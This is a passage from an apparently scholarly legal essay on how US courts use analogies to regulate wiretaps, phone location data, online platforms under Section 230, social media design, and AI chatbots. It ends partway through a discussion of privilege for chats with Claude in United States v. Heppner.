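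The dissenters instead compared wiretapping to opening mail. Fifty years earlier, the Court had said that officials needed a warrant to open a sealed letter in the post. Brandeis saw no real difference between a private letter and a private call, except that a wiretap exposes the people at both ends of the line. Taft replied that the Amendment mentions papers, which include letters, and that Congress could protect telephone calls by statute. He was reading the Amendment much as Bourquin had read the whisky law. But physical entry had mattered mainly because it exposed people's private lives, and a wiretap could now do that without entry.

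The Court abandoned Taft's approach in *Katz v. United States* (1967), by seven votes to one. FBI agents had attached a microphone to the outside of a public telephone booth to record a gambler's calls. The majority wrote that the Amendment "protects people, not places", and that someone who shuts the door of a booth and pays for a call is entitled to assume that no one else is listening. Justice Harlan, in a separate opinion, supplied the test that courts still use, under which officials conduct a search if they violate a person's expectation of privacy and society considers that expectation reasonable. Justice Black, dissenting, pointed out that eavesdropping was already familiar when the Amendment was written, and that the framers could have banned it.

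Courts still used analogies after Harlan's test. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), a man had robbed a woman and then made threatening calls to her. At the request of the police, the telephone company recorded the numbers he dialled. The Court held by five votes to three that this was not a search. Justice Blackmun described the company's switching equipment as the modern counterpart of the operator who once connected calls by hand. Callers had to tell the operator the number, so they could hardly expect to keep it from the company. The decision extended the third-party doctrine, under which people lose their protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else.

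The comparison is accurate but incomplete, because an operator would not normally have kept a list of everyone a customer called. Justice Marshall, dissenting, added that people choose which friends to confide in but can't realistically choose to live without a telephone.

### Phones that keep records

In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Court examined the reasons for the old rule that police don't need a warrant to search someone they arrest. An earlier case had let an officer open a cigarette packet found in a suspect's pocket. The government argued that looking through a phone was no different from looking through a wallet. Chief Justice Roberts replied that this was like calling a ride on horseback indistinguishable from a flight to the moon.

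All nine justices agreed that the police needed a warrant. The old rule existed to protect officers from weapons and to stop suspects from destroying evidence. The data on a phone can't hurt an officer, and once officers have the phone they can usually keep the suspect from erasing it. A phone also holds far more information about its owner's life than the other things a person could carry in a pocket.

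As a fallback, the government proposed letting officers look at anything on a phone that they could have found on paper. The Court rejected this too, partly because someone who might have carried two photographs in a wallet now carries thousands on a phone. Officers would also have had to decide on the spot whether an e-mail was the equivalent of a letter. This part of the opinion is relevant to any attempt to regulate a new technology by finding the paper version of each of its functions.

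*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) divided the Court five to four. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained records of the cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to, which gave an average of 101 location points a day. The government argued that the third-party doctrine applied because the phone company already had the records. Roberts wrote for the majority that a log of someone's movements revealed far more than bank records or dialled numbers. He also doubted that people "share" their location in any ordinary sense, because a phone creates the records whenever it is on and few people can manage without one. The dissenters objected that these were a company's business records like any others. The majority called its decision narrow and said only that police needed a warrant to obtain seven or more days of records.

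### Everyone near a bank

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, but a camera showed the robber apparently talking on a phone. They got a warrant that required Google to search its location records for every phone within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery. Google produced anonymous data on 19 users. The police asked for more data on nine of them and for the names of three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

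In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that obtaining phone location records from Google was a search. Justice Kagan, writing for five of them, found these records more revealing than those in *Carpenter* because they placed a phone within about 20 metres, roughly 720 times a day, and could show which floor of a building it was on. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to matter. Kagan answered that an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only the rug has still searched the house.

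Kagan also likened the records to a personal journal, which Google happened to store along with the user's e-mails and photographs. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have based it on property rights, because people who hand their car keys to a valet still own the car. Justice Alito, dissenting with Justices Thomas and Barrett, imagined that Chatrie had hired a travel agency that kept a record of his trips to improve its business. Alito argued that a nineteenth-century grand jury could have demanded those records, and that Chatrie could not have objected that this was a search.

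Alito's example fits part of the case well. Google used the data for its own business, and users had to switch the service on, which about two-thirds of account holders had apparently not done. (Kagan replied that Google kept prompting people to switch it on without explaining how closely it would track them.) But a travel agency could tell the police only where its own customers had been, not who had passed a particular church on a particular afternoon, which is what the police wanted from Google's records.

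Gorsuch asked the majority why two hours of digital tracking should be different from following a car on public roads for two hours, which an officer may do without a warrant. Part of Kagan's answer is that an officer has to choose whom to follow beforehand, whereas police using Google's records can choose afterwards from hundreds of millions of people the company has already tracked. The distinction is convincing, but it depends on the size of the database rather than on what the police learned about Chatrie.

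The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the lower court. Google had already changed its system in 2025 to keep the data on users' phones and says it can no longer answer such warrants.

### Restoring the old balance

In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011), the law professor Orin Kerr argues that the Court's rules keep changing because new tools sometimes make it easier for the police to gather evidence and sometimes for criminals to hide it. He says judges respond by tightening or loosening the rules until the balance is roughly what it was before.

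The adjustment can favour either side. Cars helped bootleggers get away, and in 1925 the Court let officers search a car without a warrant if they had good reason to think it held contraband. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police had pointed a thermal imager at a house to detect heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The Court required a warrant and said it wanted to preserve the "degree of privacy against government" that existed when the Amendment was adopted. Kagan quoted that passage in *Chatrie*.

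Kerr's theory explains these cases better than any comparison between devices does. It shows why the Court treated a phone differently from a wallet in Riley, and location records differently from bank records in Carpenter, even though the same third party may hold both kinds of records. It also gives judges a definite question to ask: what has the new tool changed?

Another law professor, David Sklansky, objected in 2015 to the idea that courts can solve privacy problems by preserving the amount of privacy that people used to have. One difficulty is that the past rarely supports a single answer. In Smith, for example, two true descriptions of life before telephones support opposite results. The first is that two criminals had to meet, and witnesses might have seen them on the way. Letting the police see dialled numbers then restores what they lost to the telephone, and Kerr has defended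 the third-party doctrine on roughly this ground. The second is that nobody had a list of everyone a person talked to, so the police gained something they had never had.

Even if judges could measure the old balance, they would still have to explain why it was the right one. Gorsuch complained in Chatrie that nobody knows whether Harlan's test concerns the privacy people do expect or the privacy they should expect. He thought judges were unsuited to answer either question.

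Alito would leave more to legislatures, as Taft had proposed for wiretaps in 1928. Some supporters of the Chatrie decision also want legislation. Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, warns that without legislation the ruling may turn out to be the peak of digital privacy protection rather than a minimum.

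## The internet as publisher, property and product

Both sides of the AI debate cite the internet in support of their view. Supporters of general law point out that courts applied old rules on libel, trespass and negligence to online services. Those who want laws written specifically for AI reply that one of those rulings was so bad that Congress overruled it within a year. Both are right about the history. American courts have compared online services to publishers, private property and, recently, dangerous products, and some of these comparisons worked much better than others.

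### A bookshop or a newspaper

A newspaper that prints a libel is liable for it much as the writer is, because an editor read the piece and chose to run it. A bookshop that sells the same libel is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the libel was there. Booksellers can't read everything they sell, and if the law required them to, they would stock very little.

CompuServe, an early online service, gave its subscribers access to Rumorville, a newsletter about journalists. The newsletter's publisher uploaded each issue without CompuServe reviewing it. The makers of a competing newsletter sued over what Rumorville had written about them. Judge Leisure (1991) ruled for CompuServe in *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc*, calling its service "in essence an electronic, for profit library", according to the case summaries at Internet Library. He reasoned that CompuServe could no more check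 every publication for libel than a library or newsstand could. Mike Godwin, a lawyer who wrote about online libel, welcomed the ruling but noted that it left open what happens when a service does know about a libel.

Prodigy, a rival of CompuServe, promoted itself as a network for families. It had guidelines for its bulletin boards, software that screened messages for offensive words, and "Board Leaders" who enforced the guidelines. In 1994 an anonymous user of its Money Talk board accused Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage, of fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. (Its founder and its president both pleaded guilty to securities fraud a few years later.)

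In May 1995 New York judge Stuart Ain held that Prodigy was a publisher because it had chosen to exercise editorial control. Ain relied partly on the company's advertising, according to Editor & Publisher's *Prodigy To Appeal State Court Decision*. Prodigy had boasted about its standards, saying that "no responsible newspaper does less". Its spokesman complained that the court had penalized the company for acting responsibly.

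The Digital Media Law Project says the ruling arguably broke from Cubby, but Ain thought he was applying the same law to different facts. Together, the two decisions perversely treated a service that removed nothing like a bookshop, and one that removed obscenities like a newspaper, liable for every libel on its boards.

Ain based his analogy on the wrong feature. A newspaper is liable because someone read the libel before printing it and could have checked it. Prodigy enforced good manners on its boards but took no responsibility for the accuracy of posts. Its users posted about 60,000 messages a day, and software that searched for swear words couldn't check whether a broker was a crook.

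### Section 230

Stratton Oakmont dropped its suit in October 1995 and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's efforts to overturn the ruling, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995). The judge, Ain, still refused to reconsider the ruling, according to MediaLawLetter (1995).

By then two members of the House, the Republican Christopher Cox and the Democrat Ron Wyden, had already proposed what became Section 230. It became law in February 1996, less than nine months after Ain's decision. Under its main provision, nobody may treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. Another provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Congress had written a rule specifically for services that carry other people's words, instead of deciding which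 older business they resembled.

But Congress wrote the rule in the terms of the old law, and the word "publisher" soon caused a dispute. Days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with jokes about the attack. It gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with the shirts. Zeran received death threats, and at one point his phone rang about every two minutes. AOL removed the first advertisement, but more appeared.

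In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Zeran argued that Section 230 protected AOL only from a newspaper's liability. He claimed that once he had complained, AOL was like a bookseller who knows that a book is libellous. A federal appeals court disagreed, holding that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so the statute protected AOL in both roles. The court also feared that if every complaint could make a service liable, the service would delete whatever anyone complained about.

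That fear was reasonable, but the decision protected services more than was needed to overrule Ain. It also removed the duty that Cubby had left in place for a service that knows about a libel. Justice Clarence Thomas questioned this reading in 2020, pointing out that the statute mentions publishers and not distributors. Countries that make platforms liable once they know about unlawful content still have platforms, so the internet probably did not depend on the broad reading.

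New York's courts might have corrected Ain's ruling without Congress's help. In 1999 the state's highest court heard a claim by a teenager whose name an impostor had used to send vulgar and threatening messages through Prodigy. It decided the case under common law without relying on Section 230, and compared Prodigy to a telephone company. The court said that removing some vulgar messages would not make Prodigy responsible for the millions in which it did not intervene. This was a better answer than Ain's, but it came more than four years later and governed only one state. Without Section 230, online services everywhere would have had a reason to stop moderating in the meantime. Supporters of bespoke law therefore have the stronger argument on this point, at least for the statute as Congress wrote it rather than as courts have interpreted it.

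### When platforms wanted to be newspapers

Online companies had fought the newspaper comparison in libel cases, but they made it themselves in free speech cases because the First Amendment largely prevents the government from telling a newspaper what to print. In 1974, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers publish replies from political candidates they had criticized. In his survey for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas notes that by the mid-2000s American courts tended to treat search engines accused of censorship like newspaper editorials. He also observes that social media companies resist being called "media companies".

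In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), eight New Yorkers who promoted democracy in China sued Baidu, the Chinese search engine, for leaving their writings out of its US search results. The judge dismissed the case, reasoning that a search engine that favours some political ideas over others is like an editor deciding which stories to run. But the rule protecting editors exists to keep governments out of their decisions, and the plaintiffs alleged that the Chinese government was behind Baidu's decision to exclude their work.

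The legal scholar Heather Whitney argued in 2018 that courts had accepted the newspaper comparison too easily and should instead look directly at what free speech requires. Genevieve Lakier, also a legal scholar, replied that the problem was which analogies courts had chosen, not their use of analogy. Courts could have used cable companies, for example. These also select what their customers can watch, yet in 1997 the Supreme Court let Congress make them carry local stations. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a court can't tell whether Baidu is more like a newspaper or a cable company without asking what free speech requires.

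In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. Texas called the platforms common carriers, as Baldwin had called telegraph companies in 1859. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a company compiling a feed like Facebook's makes expressive choices, much as a newspaper does. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to what users do online. Justice Barrett wondered whether the First Amendment would protect decisions that a platform's owners had handed over to AI.

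Congress passed Section 230 so that services could edit without becoming liable for whatever they left up, so it isn't quite fair for critics to accuse the companies of calling themselves publishers only when it suits them. As with Aereo, the same company can fall into different categories under two rules with different purposes.

The two rules do conflict at one point. The analogy that platforms had used to defeat regulation treats a feed as the company's own expression, which makes it harder to say that the company is merely carrying someone else's, and so easier to sue the company. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia drew that conclusion less than two months after *Moody*, in the case of a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a video of a choking "challenge" to her. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect it.

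### Trespass by e-mail

Companies that wanted to keep people off their computers turned to property law. A person commits trespass to chattels by interfering with someone else's movable property. In *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions* (1997), the online service CompuServe used this old claim against a company that sent huge amounts of junk e-mail to CompuServe's subscribers. Judge Graham's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* called the issues novel but ruled for CompuServe because the junk mail had taken up its disk space and processing power and had driven away some customers.

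*eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000) extended the claim further. Bidder's Edge ran a site that let people compare prices across auction websites, and its software visited eBay about 100,000 times a day. These visits made up at most about 1.5% of the requests eBay received and had not slowed the site down. The judge still ordered Bidder's Edge to stop, partly because eBay might suffer if many others did the same.

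The California Supreme Court limited the use of trespass law against unwanted e-mail in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six e-mails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees. The e-mails did not damage or slow any computers, but Intel complained that employees lost working time reading and discussing them. The court held, by four votes to three, that this was not trespass, because the harm came from what the messages said and not from any effect on Intel's machines.

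Richard Epstein had urged the court to treat computer servers like land instead. This would have decided the case, because under the common law, walking across a field without permission is trespass even if it does no harm, while briefly touching someone's car is generally not grounds for liability unless it causes harm. The majority answered that computers are movable property, like telephones and fax machines. Epstein's comparison would have removed the requirement of harm, which let the court distinguish a flood of spam from a handful of unwelcome letters. It is a little surprising that Epstein wanted to change the category, since he thinks the principles of law should stay the same while society changes.

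Two law professors criticized the idea of cyberspace as a place in the same year. Dan Hunter thought that people could hardly help thinking of the internet this way, but warned that it led judges to create too many private rights to exclude others. If every site owner can forbid access on any terms, useful services that draw on many sites, such as price comparisons, may become impossible. Mark Lemley stressed the differences between websites and physical places. A visitor's computer sends a request to a website, and software on the owner's computer determines the response, so nobody actually enters the site. He added that even if cyberspace were a place, it would not have to be private, since many real places, such as streets and parks, are open to everyone.

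Johnson and Post had used the same picture in 1996 to argue that governments should leave cyberspace to its users. In court, it mostly helped companies that owned servers to keep other people off them. (It influenced the US military too. Maas notes that treating cyberspace as a domain of conflict, alongside land, sea and air, supported the creation of a separate Cyber Command.)

### A statute about computer trespass

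While judges were developing the common law of computer trespass, Congress had written its own version, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, whose growth Dickinson traces. Its drafters were thinking of a "technologically sophisticated criminal" who broke into government or financial systems. They made it a crime to access such a computer without authorization or to "exceed authorized access." Amendments in the 1990s let private parties sue and extended the Act to any computer used in interstate commerce, which now means almost any computer connected to the internet.

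The Act's wording stayed much the same as computers became commonplace. An employee who broke a policy against personal use of office computers arguably exceeded authorized access. Companies used the Act in ordinary disputes with former staff, and prosecutors could choose whom to charge. Lower courts disagreed for years about how far the Act reached.

The Supreme Court settled the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that people exceed their authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act only if they obtain information that is off limits to them, not if they misuse information they are allowed to see. The majority warned that a broader reading would make criminals of people who embellish their online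 dating profiles. Justice Thomas, dissenting, relied on property law and gave the example of a valet, who may park a customer's car but not take it for a joyride.

Thomas's comparison fits the officer, who had clearly abused his position. It works badly for everyone else, because few people have an arrangement like a valet's with the owners of the websites they visit, and hardly anyone reads the terms of use.

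Dickinson is partly right to treat the Act as a warning, but the phrase that caused the trouble was about as broad as the standards he prefers. Congress borrowed the permission element of common law trespass, but left the requirement of harm that protected Hamidi out of the Act's basic offence. California's courts limited the common law claim about three years after the eBay ruling, whereas the Supreme Court took a quarter of a century after the 1996 amendment to limit the statute.

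### Design as the harm

To get around Section 230, anyone suing a social media company must base the claim on something the company itself did. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) opened the way for such suits. Snap, which owns Snapchat, had offered a filter that displayed how fast a user was moving, and two families blamed the filter for encouraging their sons to speed before a fatal crash in 2017. A federal appeals court let them sue because a company's duty to design a reasonably safe product is separate from publishing.

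The first social media addiction lawsuit to reach a jury tested how far this argument goes. The plaintiff, K.G.M., was a 20-year-old woman who began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She sued in July 2023, blaming features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and algorithmic recommendations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Instagram's owner, Meta, and YouTube's owner, Google, as defendants.

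Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction trial* that Meta blamed K.G.M.'s turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her troubles. YouTube compared itself to television and produced data showing that she had watched its endlessly scrolling short videos for an average of about a minute a day. K.G.M. had to prove only that the apps were a "substantial factor", not the sole cause.

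On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, ten of the twelve jurors sided with her. They awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, and found Meta responsible for 70% of the harm.

The jury did not have to decide whether Instagram is a product, though people often call its decision a product liability verdict. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had dismissed the strict product liability claims in 2023 because the apps were not enough like tangible products, but she let the negligence claims continue. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube does not contain the word "product". Jurors used it to decide whether YouTube was negligent in its design or operation, whether it should have known of a danger to minors, and whether a "reasonable platform designer or operator" would have warned them.

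This is the best recent evidence for extending general law. Negligence covers careless conduct of any kind, so the court could avoid an argument about whether an app resembles a physical product. The comparison with products had more influence outside the courtroom. K.G.M.'s lawyers, in the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), called the case the technology industry's "Big Tobacco" moment. The tobacco comparison makes sense as a prediction about lawsuits but is weaker as an account of the harm, because cigarettes harm smokers in much the same way, while a feed's effects depend on the user and the content.

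That dependence is also the verdict's main weakness. Because of Section 230, the court told jurors to disregard the content of anything K.G.M. had seen. But people scroll through a feed to see the posts, so it is hard to say how much harm the feed did apart from them. The speed filter was a clearer case, since Snap made it and it was dangerous whatever message a user attached. Even some of Meta's opponents were uneasy about the verdict. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company", but warns people to understand what they are cheering for.

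Kuhl rejected this objection on 9 June, when she refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found substantial evidence that the design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content", as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports. In her view, Section 230 did not address the companies' design choices. Meta appealed in July, and Google said it would too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

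Thousands of similar claims are pending, but the companies have mostly avoided further verdicts. A second Los Angeles trial began in late October with two teenage plaintiffs. Meta settled with one plaintiff just before the trial and with the other plaintiff two days after jury selection started, and Snap settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Settlements compensate people and may change how companies behave, but they don't clarify the law.

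The largest sums have come from cases brought by governments. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that in August Meta agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory, and agreed to change how its apps work for teenagers. In October a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about privacy and hate speech. Meta will appeal. The largest penalty rested on the least novel claim, an ordinary complaint of deception that required no theory about addictive design.

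### "Do not repeat social media"

K.G.M.'s case supports the complaint that legislators waited too long to regulate social media. General law can work but still come too late to protect a child. The jury reached its verdict about fourteen years after K.G.M. first used YouTube, and by then the companies were worth trillions of dollars.

But Congress did act early. It passed Section 230 before Facebook, YouTube or Instagram existed, and that law protected companies more broadly than its purpose required. In 1998 it also required websites to get parents' consent before collecting personal data from children under 13, but this did not keep young children off the apps. Instagram set its minimum age at 13, and K.G.M. joined when she was nine.

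Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, draws more specific lessons from social media. Belli helped found a team at Twitter that studied the ethics of its algorithms, and saw how easily companies could withdraw researchers' access to data when no law required them to provide it. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. In 2023 Twitter began charging for data that academics had received free, and in 2024 Meta closed a tool that outsiders used to monitor its platforms. European law now gives researchers a right to such data. Belli points out that AI companies likewise choose and run most of their own safety tests, and that the EU's AI Act and California's main AI safety law depend largely on what companies report about themselves.

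This lesson seems sound because it doesn't depend on chatbots resembling social networks or on anyone predicting correctly which harms will matter. If legislators had required access to data in 2010, they would have learned about harms they had not predicted. Researchers still disagree about how much social media has contributed to teenagers' depression, and better data might have narrowed that disagreement.

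The case for compulsory access is, if anything, stronger for chatbots. Outsiders can study a social media algorithm by collecting what it shows on public profiles, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. However, Belli also wants stronger privacy law, because people tell chatbots secrets that social media companies could only infer, and OpenAI already shows advertisements to some ChatGPT users. An auditor may need to read the same conversations that a privacy law should protect. The comparison with social media is little help with that problem, and Belli draws on food safety law instead to describe good oversight.

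The internet's early history also supports being careful about granting immunity, a lesson that advocates of regulation mention less often. Congress had a good reason to overrule Ain's decision, but in thirty years it has substantially narrowed Section 230 only once, in 2018, for sex trafficking. Well-funded companies have a reason to lobby for the repeal of a new duty that proves too strict and to defend an immunity that proves too broad, and the people such an immunity leaves without a remedy are usually less organized. Legislators considering protection for AI developers could follow the narrower version of the 1996 law by identifying the bad ruling or specific liability they want to prevent and protecting companies only from that.

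## Chatbots and AI agents in court

Congress told courts in 1996 how to treat online services, but it has not told them how to classify a chatbot. Lawyers therefore argue by comparison, in what the Institute for Law & AI survey calls "battles of analogies". Plaintiffs seeking damages from an AI company call its chatbot a product, while the company calls it a speaker. When one side wants to read the other's chats, it compares the chatbot to a stranger, and the other side compares it to a notebook.

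### Product or speaker

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional roles. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media, according to Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* Setzer killed himself in February 2024, moments after messaging a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, its founders and Google, which had licensed the developer's software.

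Garcia called the app a defective product. The company replied that the app's output was speech protected by the First Amendment or, failing that, that the app was a service rather than a product. It compared itself to the musicians, film-makers and game publishers whom parents had sued after earlier deaths. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the free-market think tank AEI, agrees that a "mountain" of precedent favoured dismissing such suits.

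In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She thought the company had named protected media without showing that chatbots share the feature for which those media are protected. Futurism quotes her as writing that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program behind chatbots.) She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for those about the ideas its characters expressed.

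A federal appeals court had drawn a similar line in 1991. Two people sued the publisher of an encyclopedia of mushrooms after they relied on it, ate the wrong ones and needed liver transplants. They argued that the book was a product, since courts had counted aeronautical charts as products. The court compared a chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. It ruled for the publisher because authors who faced strict liability for their ideas might keep them to themselves. It added that software that fails to do its job might be a product.

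On that reasoning, a chatbot that calculates a drug dose resembles the chart, while one that plays a character from fantasy fiction is more like the book. Garcia's case was therefore harder to fit under product law than many later cases will be. But a company's decision about whether to check a user's age doesn't involve anyone's ideas, so the line Conway drew fits the reason for the rule.

Her ruling on speech is less satisfactory. She also held that the company could invoke its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", according to the Associated Press report that MarketBeat republished. If users have that right, it is hard to see why the output might not be speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans who wanted to receive communist propaganda by post, without deciding that the foreign senders had any rights. A chatbot's output might likewise deserve protection for its readers'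 sake, even if nobody is speaking. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech* (2025) called Conway's answer unfortunate, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory.

No appeal court has reviewed the ruling. Defendants can't automatically appeal such a ruling in the middle of a case, and in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories might give plaintiffs "false hope". The settlement suggests that the hope had some basis, but it didn't develop the law beyond the trial judge's ruling.

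Since then, plaintiffs have avoided relying on one label. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in his death, pleading negligence as well as product liability. Negligence is also the claim in dozens of suits over a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned an account linked to the killer for violent content eight months before the shooting, but a second account stayed active (Lee, 2026, *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*).

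In those suits, a psychotherapist is a natural comparison for OpenAI. Since 1976 California has required therapists who learn that a patient is a serious danger to someone to take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI, like a therapist, had seen signs of danger that other people had not. But a therapist has met the patient and usually knows who is at risk, whereas OpenAI had messages from one of several hundred million users. A court can weigh this similarity and these differences when it decides what reasonable care required, without deciding whether ChatGPT is a therapist.

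### False statements and Section 230

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a gun rights group's lawsuit. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, of embezzling the group's money. The suit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the answer was false, and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

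In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* by applying ordinary defamation law. She did not have to decide whether ChatGPT is more like a newspaper or a typewriter. She found that Riehl, who read ChatGPT's statement about Walters, had not believed it and had good reason not to. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, since it had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them. He also admitted that he had suffered no loss.

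Any one of those reasons was enough, and the result seems right, but the reliance on warnings could do harm in later cases. OpenAI sells ChatGPT partly as a source of information, and a newspaper could not escape liability by printing a notice that some of its stories may be wrong. The case would have been a much better test if a reader had believed the accusation and cancelled a contract with Walters. Cason's decision came from a state trial court, so it does not bind other judges who hear a case like that. Another prominent claim, by the activist Robby Starbuck against Meta, was settled in August 2025.

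OpenAI did not rest its defence on Section 230, probably because the statute's wording is against it. Section 230 covers only information supplied by *another* "information content provider", which it defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. ChatGPT alone composed the accusation against Walters. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point from the bench in 2023, saying that AI can generate poetry and that such content goes beyond selecting what others have written. Cox and Wyden, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it does not cover generative AI.

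The best argument for applying Section 230 to chatbots is that Congress protected services that carry more posts than they can read, and no developer can read everything its model writes. But Section 230 left the victim of a libel free to sue whoever had posted it. If the statute covered false claims that a chatbot made up, the victim would often have nobody to sue. The argument is stronger when a chatbot accurately quotes a web page, because the victim can sue the page's author. Summaries fall in between, and courts will probably have to ask whether the false part came from the page or the chatbot.

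### Employee, agent or separate person

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt to book a flight immediately and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot had linked to another page of the site, which said the airline did not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before British Columbia's small claims tribunal that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot, told customers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was simply part of the website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It ordered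 Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

Air Canada would have lost even if the tribunal had accepted its comparison of the chatbot to staff, because a company is generally liable for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work. The airline was liable whether the chatbot resembled a clerk or a leaflet, because it had provided the chatbot for customers to rely on. The tribunal's decisions do not bind courts, but hardly anyone has defended the airline's position. California has since ruled out a version of that argument by statute. From January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously.

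In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", liable for the damage they cause. Cofone (2018) quotes its reasoning that the more autonomous robots are, the less they can be "simple tools in the hands of other actors". The Commission did not take up the idea. A robot with no money can't compensate anyone, so the main effect of making it liable might have been to protect its maker.

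The Parliament's worry was still reasonable. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up whose founder gives AI agents general instructions and leaves them to gather market data and write the pitch to investors. An agent might break a website's terms or exaggerate a forecast without the founder knowing. Kolt calls such agents "de facto subjects of law" because their conduct complies with the law or breaks it even though they are not legal persons. If an employee had done the same, the employer would usually be liable without being personally at fault, but when software does it, a plaintiff may have to prove that the founder was careless. Treating the agent as an employee would therefore make it easier for victims to establish liability than treating it as a tool does.

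*Mobley v. Workday* is about another kind of agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and never got one. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued Workday, not the employers. American discrimination law mostly binds employers, but it defines "employer" to include an employer's agents.

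Workday said it only supplied software, which its customers controlled. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency, because it did not find workers for employers. But she let Mobley argue that it was the employers' agent. If his account was correct, employers had given Workday some of the work of rejecting applicants that they had traditionally done themselves. A company that supplies a spreadsheet has no such role, even if a manager uses the spreadsheet to sort applicants.

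Lin reasoned that employers could "gut" the law if they could escape it by delegating decisions to software, and that the law covers agents to prevent this. She treated Workday, rather than its software, as the agent, so she did not have to decide whether a program can discriminate on purpose or owe anyone loyalty. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that customers using its tools rejected 1.1 billion applications during the period in question. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

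### Stranger or notebook

On 10 February 2026 two federal judges reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether people who discuss a lawsuit with a chatbot can keep the discussion from the other side. The cases involved attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit.

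In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that prosecutors could read roughly 31 documents about his defence that Bradley Heppner had written with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Heppner was a financial executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. His lawyers had not told him to use Claude. The FBI found the documents in a search of his home.

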